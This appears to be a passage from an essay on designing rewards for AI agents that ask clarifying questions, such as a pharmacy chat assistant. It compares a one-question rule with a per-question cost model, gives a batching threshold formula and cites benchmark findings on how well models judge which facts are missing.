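An agent can answer correctly without asking the right questions. Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered 60–70% of cases in MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, from the incomplete opening information alone.

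Training can also improve answers and questions at the same time. In the CIGAsk experiments, the untrained 7B model scored 0.312 when it answered directly. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 0.581, although the fine-tuned model never asked for clarification. The final score was 0.795, so more than half of the improvement came before the model learned to ask questions.

MT-InfoSeek instead measures "final sufficiency", meaning whether the facts an agent has collected leave only one possible answer. Huang and colleagues also give the agent several versions of each problem, with the same opening information but different hidden answers, so that it can't succeed by always guessing the most likely answer. They found that models usually notice when something is missing but underestimate how much. In logic problems that lacked two facts, models underestimated the number of missing facts about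 four times as often as they overestimated it.

Final sufficiency would make a poor reward by itself. It too is a coverage reward, because asking another question can't make the collected facts less sufficient, so an agent trained on it would have an incentive to ask about everything. Measuring it also requires knowing which facts determine the answer, which a pharmacist's log doesn't record.

### A fixed rule or a price for effort

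The alternative to a fixed rule is to charge the agent for the customer's time. Suppose each message costs the customer w seconds of waiting and each question costs q seconds to answer. If there is a probability d that the assistant will need a follow-up, asking it now costs q. Holding it back costs d(w + q) on average, because it might need a message of its own later. Asking now is cheaper when

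d > q/(w + q)

If each message adds twice as much time as each question, the assistant should include any follow-up with more than a one-in-three chance of being necessary. For a bug report with a day's wait between replies, the threshold is close to zero, which justifies a long batch. Questions that are certain to be necessary always belong together, because by this measure a one-question rule is never faster for them and takes 2w seconds longer for three independent facts.

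The formula leaves out some of the reasons for the one-question rule. People may skip the later questions in a long message, or reply "yes" to three at once. A single question is easier to read on a phone, and its answer is easier to interpret. The rule is also simple to grade and leaves little room for justifying a particular list of questions, provided the grader counts the facts requested rather than question marks.

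Current models may not be good enough at planning batches to benefit from more freedom. When Huang and colleagues asked models to name the smallest set of facts that would settle a logic problem, no model chose the exact set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were. An effort penalty relies on the agent being able to estimate d, and a model that can't will ask the wrong batch of questions.

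For a pharmacy chat with quick replies and only a few facts to collect, the fixed rule seems the better choice, except for a short standard set of independent questions that every customer should answer anyway. For slower exchanges, a per-question penalty is better, or a reward like F1 that allows good batches. A pharmacy could estimate w from its logs, using reply times and the share of customers who leave after each message, but q is harder to estimate because logs rarely show how long someone spent on each part of a reply.
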